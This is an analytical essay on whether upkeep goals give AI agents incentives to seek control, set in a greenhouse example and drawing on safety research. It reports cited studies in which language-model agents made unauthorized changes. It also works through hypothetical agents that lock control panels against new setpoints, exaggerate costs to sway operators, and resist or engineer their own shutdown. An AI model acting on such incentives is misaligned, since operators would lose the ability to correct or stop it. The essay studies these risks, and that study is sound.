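Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that step* avoids offsetting, but it doesn't penalise damage that doing nothing would also have caused. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash that spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Many upkeep agents are in a similar position. If doing nothing on a freezing night would kill the plants, the agent receives no penalty for damage that the frost would have done anyway.

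Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally defined the problem in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their agent receives an extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks. An *interference incentive* exists if, when the agent has no task to do, some policy earns more of this extra reward than a baseline policy such as doing nothing.

The simplest example has two states, which we can think of as a whole tomato and one that a visitor has eaten. If the agent does nothing, the visitor eats the tomato, and this can't be undone. Stopping the visitor keeps both states available for future tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has an incentive to stop the visitor unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to require an eaten tomato as a whole one.

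To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been achievable under the baseline policy. In the sushi world, this reduced interference from once per episode to zero. When a neural network approximated the rewards, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. Their proof that the method works covers only environments without randomness, and they leave open how to choose the baseline.

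This solution has a more serious problem when the task is upkeep. Krakovna and colleagues count a departure from the baseline as interference only if it has some purpose other than the current task. In their experiments, preserving the sushi was a side effect of the penalty. If an agent's *task* is to keep the sushi uneaten, taking it away from a hungry human is part of the task, and the method doesn't remove the agent's incentive to do so. The designer has to rule out such actions in the task itself or by limiting the agent's permissions.

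These experiments from 2018 and 2020 are small, but work on the problem has continued. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility, replacing the fixed weight β with one that adjusts during use and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on language-model agents that could do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of harmful favours in the paper's trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the rate at which agents did favours from 77.5% to 70.5%.

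*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges each change by whether the user authorized it, so it doesn't need to choose a baseline state. It tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In one task, the user asks only for a reply to a customer's email, but an agent might also comment on a linked internal ticket. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. They made many of these changes because they guessed what an ambiguous request meant. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

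This is good evidence that recent agents sometimes exceed their authority while doing ordinary work. But the tasks were short errands, and the benchmark measures whether agents stay within their permissions, not whether they cause harm. We can't tell from these results whether a maintenance goal would make such behaviour more common.

### The dark room

A regulator can also reduce the variety it faces by withdrawing to simpler surroundings. This possibility underlies an objection to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, organisms perceive and act to minimize surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability that their model assigns to what they sense. Hardly anything unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so the theory seems to imply that animals should find one and stay there.

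*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist replies that the objection confuses the entropy of the sensations, H(s), which is lowest in the dark room, with their average surprise relative to the agent's model m, H(s|m). If the model gives darkness a probability of 1%, a permanently dark room has zero entropy, but each look at it carries −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.64 bits of surprise. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised for the same reason.

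On this view, whether a dark room is attractive depends on the organism. Some animals have evolved to live in caves, so a dark room isn't surprising for them. The physicist adds that an agent that minimizes surprise becomes a model of its environment, and cites Conant and Ashby's theorem as consistent with this. However, their proof gives little support to such a strong claim. The philosopher worries that the reply is too accommodating, since it is compatible with a very large range of ways to live.

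The argument resumed in 2020 with Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem*, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They reject the obvious answer that hunger would drive a person out of a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. It gets worse until the person dies. They accept that an organism which predicts it will leave dark rooms has a reason to leave. But if we can add such a prediction whenever we need one, the theory can explain any behaviour. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

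Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions about the body's own condition have high precision from birth, which means that the brain gives them a lot of weight. A hungry person therefore acts to make the prediction of a full stomach come true instead of revising it. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, say that an agent which minimizes surprise over a long period has a reason to seek information. It leaves the room and accepts more surprise now because what it learns will reduce surprise later. They also argue that the mathematics of this proposal yields testable predictions, for example about eye movements. This is the better answer to the charge of triviality, although they concede that the proposal may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

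The charge matters less for an agent with a maintenance goal, because the grower specifies the target in advance and we don't have to infer it from what the agent does. The dark room is a good option only if conditions there are within the target set. Suppose an agent can move tomato plants to a cellar with a steady temperature of 12 °C. An agent that minimizes entropy, as Conant and Ashby's definition of success requires, has a reason to move them, but an agent that has to keep the plants between 18 and 24 °C does not. If the cellar is at a steady 21 °C, the second agent has a reason to move them too, and they will die for lack of light unless the grower has also asked for healthy plants.

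Seth and colleagues' reply only partly applies to this agent. Exploring is worthwhile if the agent could use what it learns to keep the plants in range later. In a cellar that is certain to stay at 21 °C, the agent has nothing useful to learn about the temperature.

Withdrawal therefore gives the agent an alternative to controlling its surroundings, but the calm place may need upkeep. If the grower asks for healthy plants, the cellar needs lamps. The plants would then depend on the electricity supply instead of the weather and the visitors, so the agent would have a reason to protect that supply.

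## What an indefinite horizon adds

An agent that keeps its plants in a cellar has a reason to protect the electricity supply. For some upkeep tasks with no end date, no amount of protection is enough, because even a tiny risk of failure will eventually lead to one, but for others the agent can fully meet the goal with modest equipment and then stop adding protection. Which case applies depends on how large disturbances can get, whether failure is permanent and how success is counted over time. The greenhouse calculations below use invented numbers for illustration.

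### Disturbances with a maximum size

Let x be the difference in °C between the greenhouse and 21 °C, so that the target set runs from −3 to 3. Suppose that in each time step x changes to

x′ = 1.2x + u + w.

Here u is the agent's heating or cooling, at most 1.5 °C either way, and w is a disturbance of at most 1 °C either way that arrives after the agent acts. The factor of 1.2 makes an uncorrected deviation grow by 20% per step. A real greenhouse would usually drift towards the outdoor temperature instead, but a system whose deviations grow is harder to regulate.

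At x = 2.5, the deviation would grow to 3 without cooling. Full cooling reduces this to 1.5, and the worst disturbance brings it back to 2.5. The agent can repeat this forever, and it can do at least as well from any smaller deviation. At x = 2.6, even with full cooling, repeated worst disturbances push the deviation to 2.62, then 2.644, and out of the target set on the ninth step. The *viable set*, the states from which some policy can keep the system in its target set forever, therefore runs from 18.5 to 23.5 °C.

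*Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) calls this set the "viability kernel", a term from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, and control engineers call it the maximal controlled invariant set. Some authors use Aubin's term only for systems without disturbances. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) proves that from any state outside the set, disturbances can force a failure within a finite number of steps. The sets that Virgo and colleagues require of a good regulator are similar, but are defined for an agent whose policy is fixed.

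An agent that only has to last T steps can start from any deviation up to 2.5 + 0.5/1.2ᵀ °C, which is 2.92 °C for one step and 2.58 °C for ten. With no end date, the limit is 2.5 °C, so going from ten steps to an indefinite horizon lowers it by only 0.08 °C at each end of the range.

Once the agent is inside the viable set, it can succeed at every future time with certainty, so a stronger cooler or a locked door can't improve its chances. Extra control does enlarge the viable set. If the agent could cool or heat by 1.6 °C, or if it cut the largest disturbance to 0.9 °C, the whole target set would become viable. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) states the general rule that a set the agent can already hold stays holdable when the agent gains actions or the disturbances shrink. But the enlargement is useful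 only to an agent that might be outside the old set, such as one that has taken over a neglected greenhouse at 18.2 °C.

### The data-rate theorem

The same agent doesn't need increasingly good sensors either. A sensor that reports only whether the greenhouse is above or below 21 °C is enough, if the agent cools by the full 1.5 °C when it's above and heats by 1.5 °C when it's below. When x is between 0 and 2.5, 1.2x − 1.5 is between −1.5 and 1.5, so a disturbance of 1 °C can't take the result beyond 2.5 in either direction. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) present this controller in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* and show that one bit per step is enough to stabilize any system of this kind whose deviations grow by a factor of less than 2.

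The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum when the number of bits can vary from step to step. If deviations grow by a factor a in each step, the agent needs on average more than log₂ a bits per step, which is 0.26 bits for a = 1.2. The range of possible values of x stretches by a factor of 1.2 in each step, and one bit at best halves it. If information arrives too slowly to offset the stretching, the agent's uncertainty about x, and eventually x itself, grows without limit.

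A system with several variables can have several *modes*, which are patterns of deviation that grow or shrink independently. The agent needs a data rate equal to the sum of log₂ a over the unstable modes, which are those that grow. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits this version of the theorem to the control theorists Tatikonda and Mitter, who assumed bounded disturbances. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) credits Nair and Evans with extending the theorem to unbounded disturbances.

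The formula doesn't include the length of the task. An agent that regulates for a million steps receives more bits in total than one that regulates for a thousand, but it needs no more per step, so a connection that is fast enough for a long stretch of ordinary operation is also fast enough for an indefinite one.

"Stabilize" here means only that x stays bounded, which is weaker than staying between 18 and 24 °C. A narrow target set requires a higher rate. With one bit per step, the agent can guarantee only the 2.5 °C band, whereas with two bits it could keep x in a 1.43 °C band. No sensor could guarantee a band narrower than 1 °C, because the disturbance arrives after the action. The theorem is also about linear systems, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that in nonlinear systems, keeping the state in a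 set and bringing it to a point are fundamentally different problems.

If disturbances are unbounded, one will also eventually be large enough to push x off the sensor's scale. Kostina and colleagues' controller deals with this by occasionally using its one bit to check whether x is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches exponentially larger ranges until it finds x, then returns to normal operation. But this method assumes unlimited heating and cooling. With a limit of 1.5 °C, a deviation of more than 7.5 °C keeps growing even at full power and without further disturbances, so a better connection can't save the plants.

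### Asking only for recovery

A maintenance goal need not demand permanent success. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues give the example of a customer service department that has to keep its inbox empty. Requiring the inbox to be *always* empty would be too strict, since maintenance includes putting things right after they go wrong. Even requiring that it always become empty again later is too strict, because customers might send messages faster than the staff can answer them. Baral and colleagues wouldn't say that a diligent department has failed in that case, just as they wouldn't blame a cleaner for a room that stays dirty because people never stop using it.

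They propose *k-maintainability* instead. A policy k-maintains a condition if it can restore the condition within k steps from any state that the policy and earlier disturbances could have produced, as long as no new disturbance interrupts it.

In their main example, an agent has two buffers, which are storage areas that hold up to three objects each. Objects can arrive in the first buffer at any time. The agent moves them to the second, where it processes them one by one, and its goal is to keep the first empty. No policy can even guarantee that the first buffer will become empty again, because objects may keep arriving. But even if both buffers are full, the agent can process three objects and then move three across, so six steps without new arrivals are always enough to empty the first.

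This kind of goal gives the agent no reason to stop whoever delivers the objects. Its policy meets the definition no matter how rarely it gets six steps without a delivery, so fewer deliveries wouldn't make it more successful. Similarly, if a grower asked the agent to bring a greenhouse back into range within two hours of the last disturbance, the agent would have no need to keep visitors out.

The exception is a disturbance that leads to a dead end. In another of Baral and colleagues' examples, one such disturbance means that no policy k-maintains the condition for any k, and adding an action that leads out of the dead end solves the problem. An agent with a k-maintenance goal can therefore still have a reason to prevent disturbances that cause permanent failure.

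### Permanent failure

Storms have no obvious maximum size, so suppose that w follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Even if the agent could bring the greenhouse to exactly 21 °C before every disturbance, the temperature would leave the target set with a probability of 0.27% per step. No policy could have more than about a 7% chance of keeping the temperature in range for 1,000 steps.

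Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, write that over an infinite horizon, either the target set has a part that the system never leaves, or the probability of staying in the target set for ever is zero, as it is with normally distributed noise. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a similar result for disturbances that are independent, have the same distribution at every step and can fall near any value in a known bounded set. Such a system has a chance of staying in the target set for ever only if that set contains a set that no sequence of disturbances can push the system out of. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a comparable conclusion for systems with a controller. *Input-to-State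 Stability in Probability* (2023) explains that engineers commonly guarantee success only for a fixed number of steps because permanent guarantees are so often impossible.

If failure is permanent, the important quantity is the *hazard*, h, the probability that the goal fails in the next step, given that it has not failed yet. With a constant hazard, the chance of surviving T steps is (1 − h)ᵀ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the same formula for a chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right. For h = 0.001, the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. If the agent cuts its hazard to 0.0001, these chances rise to 90% and 37%. Failure is still certain eventually if the hazard stays at any fixed level above zero, so reducing it to such a level only delays the failure.

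To have a chance of lasting for ever, the agent must keep lowering the hazard. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazards of successive steps. The chance of never failing is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…, which is positive only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. It isn't enough for the hazard to fall towards zero. Compare two agents that both start with a hazard of 1%:

- The first agent's hazards are 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on. Its chance of surviving T steps is 99/(99 + T), which is 50% after 99 steps and 10% after 891, and which tends to zero.
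- The second agent's hazards are 1/10², 1/11², 1/12² and so on. It has a 90% chance of never failing at all.

An agent that maximizes the probability of never failing therefore gains from reducing its hazard at every step, however low that hazard already is. This is the clearest case in which the lack of an end date leads an agent with a modest-looking goal to seek security without limit.

But an agent can become more secure without gaining control over other people or things. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reduces the hazards from a language model's own mistakes. It divides a task into small steps, samples several answers for each and accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead. The margin k needed for a 90% chance of completing the task without an error grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if the model is right 99% of the time and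 there is only one possible wrong answer, that answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). A margin of four then gives a 99% chance of getting through a million steps, and a margin of five gives a 90% chance of getting through a billion. By slowly raising the margin, an agent could keep the sum of these hazards finite for ever, though the computation needed for each step would also grow slowly. The method works only if the errors are independent, and it does not reduce external hazards such as frost.

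The incentive also disappears if the agent can't make the sum finite. If a meteorite has a one in a billion chance of destroying the greenhouse each year whatever the agent does, the greenhouse has zero probability of lasting for ever under any policy, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Krakovna and colleagues' sushi experiment had a similar result when the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did. But if the agent thinks there is even a 1% chance that it could eventually eliminate such risks, only that possibility affects its score, so it should act as though it were true.

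### Hazards of current agents

Research on task length offers some evidence about how the hazards of AI agents change over time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues, rates an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant hazard per minute of human time could explain the results, which would make the time horizon a half-life.

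A constant hazard implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of only a quarter to a sixth, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Later analyses used Weibull curves, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the timescale and a κ below 1 means a falling hazard. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models, and Ord has withdrawn his earlier hypothesis. Even with a κ of 0.6, (t/s)^κ grows without limit as t increases, so the chance of survival still tends to zero.

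*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also argues that these curves can't show whether an agent's hazard really falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. The average hazard of the attempts still under way starts at 5.5% and falls to about 1.5% after thirty minutes, because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed. Repeated runs of the *same* task would avoid this problem. Similarly, a greenhouse that has survived a hundred nights may have been safe from the start, in which case the agent has not become better at protecting it.

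These were software tasks with a definite end, so they are weak evidence about upkeep. The direct evidence is even weaker. Sol, the tomato plant that Claude looked after, survived for 100 days. With a 3% daily risk of dying, it would have had about a 5% chance of lasting that long, so its survival is reasonable evidence that the risk was lower. But with a 2% daily risk, it would have had a 13% chance, and a plant with that risk has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving for a year.

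### Discounting

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in range until a permanent failure, discounted by a factor of γ per step. The expected total is

1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

| Hazard per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9.99 | 909 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

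Neither discounted task has an end date, but the agent gains much more from security when γ is closer to 1. Cutting the hazard from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the total by only 8% at γ = 0.9, but multiplies it by 5.5 at γ = 0.999. Further cuts add little once the hazard is well below 1 − γ, because discounting then reduces the value of the distant future much more than the risk of failure does. Without discounting, the expected total is 1/h, so every tenfold cut in the hazard makes it ten times as large.

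A discount factor close to 1 therefore matters more than the absence of an end date, and some theorems about power also depend on such a factor. It is hard to say which column describes a real agent, because a grower who instructs a language model doesn't specify a discount factor, and the model may not act as if it had a consistent one.

### Recoverable failure

Most excursions from the target set are not permanent. Suppose the greenhouse leaves the range with probability h in each step and, once outside, returns with probability r. In the long run, departures and returns must balance, so the share of time in range multiplied by h equals the share of time outside multiplied by r. The share of time in range is therefore

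r/(r + h).

With r = 0.5 and h = 0.01, the greenhouse is in range 98% of the time, so more control can add at most 2 percentage points. The agent can gain half of that either by halving the hazard or by making sure that the temperature always returns in the next step. A backup heater may therefore be as good as keeping out half the disturbances.

The agent has more to gain if recovery is slow. With r = 0.001 and the same hazard, the greenhouse is in range only 9% of the time. As r approaches zero, failure becomes permanent.

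The wording of the goal can have the same effect. If the grower asks for the temperature to be in range for a high share of the time, a cold night this year doesn't reduce what the agent can achieve next year. If the grower asks that the temperature *never* leave the range, the agent fails permanently on the first cold night, even if the heater restores the temperature within the hour. A goal of keeping the orchids alive may also rule out recovery, but for a different reason, since warming the air after a frost doesn't revive dead plants.

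### When more control keeps paying

Growing control is worthwhile for some combinations of disturbance, failure and scoring but not for others.

| Disturbances and failure | What the goal counts | What more control adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded disturbances, agent inside the viable set | Any of the measures below | Nothing |
| No dead ends | Recovery within k undisturbed steps | Nothing, once the agent can recover in k steps |
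| Unbounded disturbances, recoverable failure | Share of time in range | At most h/(r + h) |
| Unbounded disturbances, permanent failure | Discounted time in range | Little, once h is well below 1 − γ |
| Unbounded disturbances, permanent failure | Total time in range | Each halving of the hazard doubles the total |
| Unbounded disturbances, permanent failure | Probability of never failing | A gain at every step, if the sum of hazards can be finite |

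Only the last two rows reward control without limit, and both require permanent failure and a goal that gives the distant future full weight.

The table leaves out the cost of control. Suppose each step in range is worth £1, and the agent can halve its hazard any number of times for £50 each, starting from 0.01. At γ = 0.999, it does best by paying seven times, which reduces the hazard to 1 in 12,800. An eighth payment would add only £35 to the expected total. At γ = 0.9, the first halving is worth only 40p, so the agent doesn't pay for any. Without discounting, the agent never stops paying, because the first halving is worth £100 and each later one is worth twice as much as the one before.

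Costs usually rise as the easy improvements run out. If each halving costs three times as much as the one before, the third costs £450, and even the agent that doesn't discount stops after two. But an agent that maximizes only the probability of never failing has no reason to stop because of the price, unless spending now would leave it less able to reduce hazards later, so the grower has to include the cost in the goal.

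Unknown disturbances have the opposite effect, because they can give an agent a reason to want more control even when it already seems safe. The viable set in the first example depends on no disturbance exceeding 1 °C. If the true maximum is 1.2 °C, the agent can control only deviations up to 1.5 °C. Above a maximum of 1.25 °C, the viable set is empty. An agent that isn't sure of the maximum can protect itself with stronger heating and cooling. For example, raising the limit on u from 1.5 to 2 °C would let it cope with disturbances up to 1.67 °C.

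This protection fails against disturbances of more than 3 °C, which take the greenhouse out of range even from exactly 21 °C. No heater can prevent this, because the disturbance arrives after the agent has acted. The agent would need an earlier warning, a buffer or control over the source. Doubt about the largest possible disturbance can therefore lead an agent to shift from improving its responses to controlling its surroundings.

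Experience reduces this doubt only slowly. Wu and colleagues' method can certify a system from a finite sample of disturbances without knowing how likely each one is, but someone still has to specify the set of values that a disturbance can take. An agent that has seen 1,000 quiet nights can be fairly confident that the hazard is below 0.3% a night, but at 0.3% a greenhouse has only a one in three chance of surviving another year.

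## Whether upkeep goals have power-seeking incentives of their own

The results so far suggest an argument that upkeep rewards power:

1. Lasting upkeep needs responses that match the disturbances.
2. It also needs knowledge of what causes them.
3. Controlling the causes is often the best remedy.
4. Without an end date, new threats keep arriving.
5. Operators who may retarget the agent or switch it off are among the threats.

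Upkeep therefore rewards an agent for gaining power, including power over its operators.

Each of the first four premises holds only under certain conditions. An agent needs more responses only if some disturbance would push the outcome outside the target set and no buffer absorbs it. It needs to know the causes of disturbances only if it can't react to their effects in time. Controlling a cause is the best remedy only if the agent can influence that cause and the alternatives serve its goal less well. New threats justify ever more protection only if disturbances have no maximum size, failure is permanent and the goal doesn't discount the distant future.

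The fifth premise matters most for safety, because operators are the people who could correct an agent that has begun to take too much control. Whether operators count as disturbances depends on how the goal is worded. The comparisons below show what an agent would have reason to do under each wording if it took the words literally. They are not predictions about language models, which might read the same words more sensibly.

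### A new setpoint

Suppose a grower tells an agent to keep a greenhouse at 20 °C and later wants to lower it to 16 °C for a winter crop. A temperature of 16 °C fails the original goal, however good the grower's reasons. An agent that expects the change therefore has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by locking the control panel. If the goal were instead to keep the greenhouse between 18 and 24 °C, the agent would have no reason to object to a new setting of 22 °C, but it would still have a reason to prevent one of 16 °C.

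The instruction "keep it at whatever the operator now sets" avoids this problem as long as "now" refers to each later moment. If it refers to the day of the instruction, the target stays at 20 °C forever. With the first meaning, 16 °C is a success once the dial reads 16 °C. But the agent then has to control the gap between the air and the dial, and turning the dial from 20 to 16 °C immediately opens a gap of 4 °C. The agent would do better if the grower rarely touched the dial, or set it to whatever temperature the greenhouse reaches without heating, so it has a control incentive for the grower's choices if it can influence them. An agent that also advises the grower could exaggerate the cost of difficult settings.

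One remedy is to ask only that the agent be able to reach any new setting within two hours, as in Baral and colleagues' goals of recovery. The agent then has no reason to influence the grower, except to discourage settings the heater can't reach in that time, such as 24 °C on a frosty night.

Another remedy is to score the agent against the setting that a separate model predicts the grower would have chosen without the agent's influence. This adapts Everitt and colleagues' suggestion for systems that recommend posts. But when the prediction is wrong, the agent scores highest by following it and ignoring the dial, even though the wording was meant to keep the grower in charge.

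### Shutdown

The goal "keep the greenhouse in range" doesn't specify who should do the work. Switching off the agent is a disturbance if the greenhouse would then drift out of range. But if the grower replaces the agent with a thermostat that works equally well, the goal gives the agent no reason to resist, and if the thermostat works better, the agent has a reason to prefer the replacement. If the goal were instead that the *agent* must keep the greenhouse in range, any replacement would count as a failure.

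If the goal is "keep it in range while you are assigned to", the temperature stops mattering once the assignment ends. Shutdown is then no longer a failure, but the agent may still have a reason to influence when it happens. Suppose the greenhouse has a 1% chance of leaving the range on any night and can always recover by the next night.

- If the goal is *never* to leave the range during the assignment, the agent has a 37% chance of succeeding over 100 nights. If the grower dismisses it before the first night, it can't fail, so it has a reason to get itself dismissed.
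- If the goal is to have as many nights in range as possible during the assignment, the agent can expect 99 from 100 nights and 198 from 200. It has a reason to prolong the assignment.
- If the goal is a high *share* of nights in range, the agent can expect 99% whatever the length. It has no reason to change the length unless some nights are harder than others, in which case it might prefer to leave before winter.

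A designer could also credit a dismissed agent with the score it would have expected from staying. In the second case, an agent dismissed with 100 nights left would receive 99 points, so it would gain nothing by prolonging or shortening the assignment. The credit has to be accurate, because the agent would have a reason to resist dismissal if it were too low and a reason to seek dismissal if it were too high. Even with an accurate credit, the agent has no reason to keep its off switch working.

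| Wording | Is a new setpoint a disturbance? | Is shutdown without a replacement a disturbance? | Remaining reason to influence the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it at 20 °C | Yes | Yes, if the temperature then drifts | To prevent both |
| Keep it in range | Only if it lies outside the range | Yes, if the greenhouse then leaves the range | To prevent harmful changes |
| Keep it at whatever the operator now sets | Yes, until the air reaches the new setting | Yes, if the air then departs from the setting | To encourage few changes and easy settings |
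| Never let it leave the range while assigned | Only if it lies outside the range | No | To get dismissed early |
| Maximize nights in range while assigned | Only if it lies outside the range | No, but it ends the chance to score | To prolong the assignment |
| Maximize the share of nights in range while assigned | Only if it lies outside the range | No | None over length, if all nights are alike |

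### Is any of this special to upkeep?

The arguments that an agent has reason to avoid shutdown and prevent changes to its goal don't depend on the goal being one of upkeep. An agent told to warm the greenhouse by Friday can't finish if the grower switches it off on Wednesday. Tarsney illustrates the general argument with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an agent that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Similarly, reprogramming a paperclip maximizer to minimize paperclips would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so its original goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

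Upkeep gives operators more time to switch the agent off or change its goal. If the grower has a 0.1% chance each day of switching the agent off, the risk is about 0.5% over a five-day task and 97% over a ten-year one. If the agent only has to warm the greenhouse by Friday, the grower can give it a new goal on Saturday without affecting its success at the first.

Another difference is that upkeep agents tend to undo what people do. If the grower opens the vents to cool the greenhouse for a repair, a thermostat set to 20 °C turns on the heater. It works against the grower even though it has no representation of the grower or of any opposition, and it can resist only as far as the heater's power allows. An agent that can also close the vents or cancel the repair could resist much more effectively. An agent that had finished a one-time task would have no reason to respond.

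Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must protect its goals from change. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices instrumental rationality would favour. He finds a bias towards preserving desires, but describes an exception in which an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button reverses the change. The agent best serves its present goal by letting that goal change repeatedly.

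Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating the requirement to take the means to its goals. This is more convincing for an agent that drops its own goal than for one deciding today whether to stop the grower from changing the setpoint tomorrow. The second agent still has the goal of maintaining 20 °C today, and locking the control panel is a means to it.

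### Where an agent can remain

The best-known theorems about power and shutdown come from Turner and colleagues. Their main theorem is about agents that maximize average reward per step, which is the limiting case as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In that limit, only the states where an agent can remain matter, because early steps lose weight as γ rises. If every step gives a reward of 1, the first ten steps contribute 1 − γ¹⁰ of the discounted total, which is 65% at γ = 0.9 but only 1% at γ = 0.999.

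To describe where an agent can remain, they use *recurrent state distributions*, which give the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. Let f(γ) be a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state under some policy. The policy's recurrent state distribution is

d = lim (γ → 1) of (1 − γ) f(γ).

If an agent settles in one state, that state's share of its time is 1 and every other state's share is 0. If it alternates between two states, each has a share of ½. The average reward per step is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its share. An agent that maximizes average reward therefore only has to compare the distributions of time across states that it can reach.

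Suppose the agent can settle in just three states, off, warm and cool, whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Off is best in two of the six possible assignments of rewards. In either of those two, swapping the rewards of off and warm makes warm best, and swapping those of off and cool makes cool best. Each assignment that makes shutdown best therefore corresponds to two that make staying on best. If the agent could settle in ten states with different rewards, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the assignments.

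Turner and colleagues generalize this reasoning to sets of recurrent state distributions. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger. For any given collection of rewards, at least as many assignments then favour ending up in the larger set as favour the smaller. (The theorem also requires that the two sets share no states with the other distributions that could be optimal.)

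It follows that agents which maximize average reward tend not to stay in any given state. They may pass through it on the way to another, but they can't leave a permanent shutdown, so they tend to avoid shutdown altogether. They also tend to avoid dying in the video game Pac-Man, because "game over" is only one final state and a living player can reach thousands of others. This holds for most possible ways of rewarding the game's states, including many that are nothing like its usual score.

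Another of their results reflects the difference between recoverable and permanent failure. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.999, an excursion that the agent can reverse in one step therefore lowers its power by at most 0.001, whereas a permanent failure can lower it by far more.

The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully. The main theorem applies only to average reward, and Turner and colleagues leave discount factors (γ) just below 1 to future work. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to take resources from others when γ is close to 1. They expect agents to prevent their own shutdown only "if physically possible", and an agent that controls only a heater may have no way to do so.

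Optimal policies also don't always seek power. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔. The second action is still optimal for two thirds of randomly chosen reward functions, because going to the state with more power is a detour.

### From most goals to one goal

A result about most reward functions doesn't show what a particular upkeep goal rewards. A goal with a wide target set is unusual because many states satisfy it equally. Suppose the agent can settle in ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the goal gives a reward of 1 to seven states and 0 to the other three. In 70% of the possible assignments, shutdown is among the seven and ties for best, so the goal gives the agent no reason to avoid it. The theorem still holds, because no assignment makes shutdown better than every alternative. If only one state satisfied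 the goal, shutdown would be best in 10% of assignments.

For a real greenhouse, we can check whether it would stay in range with the agent off instead of counting assignments. It usually wouldn't, because a grower who didn't need the agent would have little reason to install it. A useful upkeep goal will therefore often give the agent *some* reason to avoid shutdown without a replacement. This argument supports the fifth premise better than the theorem does, but it depends on facts about the greenhouse and no longer holds once the grower has a good thermostat ready.

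Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems don't account for how designers choose goals. We want to know what agents will do given the choices designers actually make, not what they would do if nobody exercised judgement. At most, the theorems show that designers need some judgement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

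Thorstad develops the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make robbery attractive, but that doesn't show the person could easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most ways of assigning the values favour a crime, yet the person is hardly more likely to commit one. An agent likewise acts on the goal it has, and permutations of that goal matter only if training could easily have produced them.

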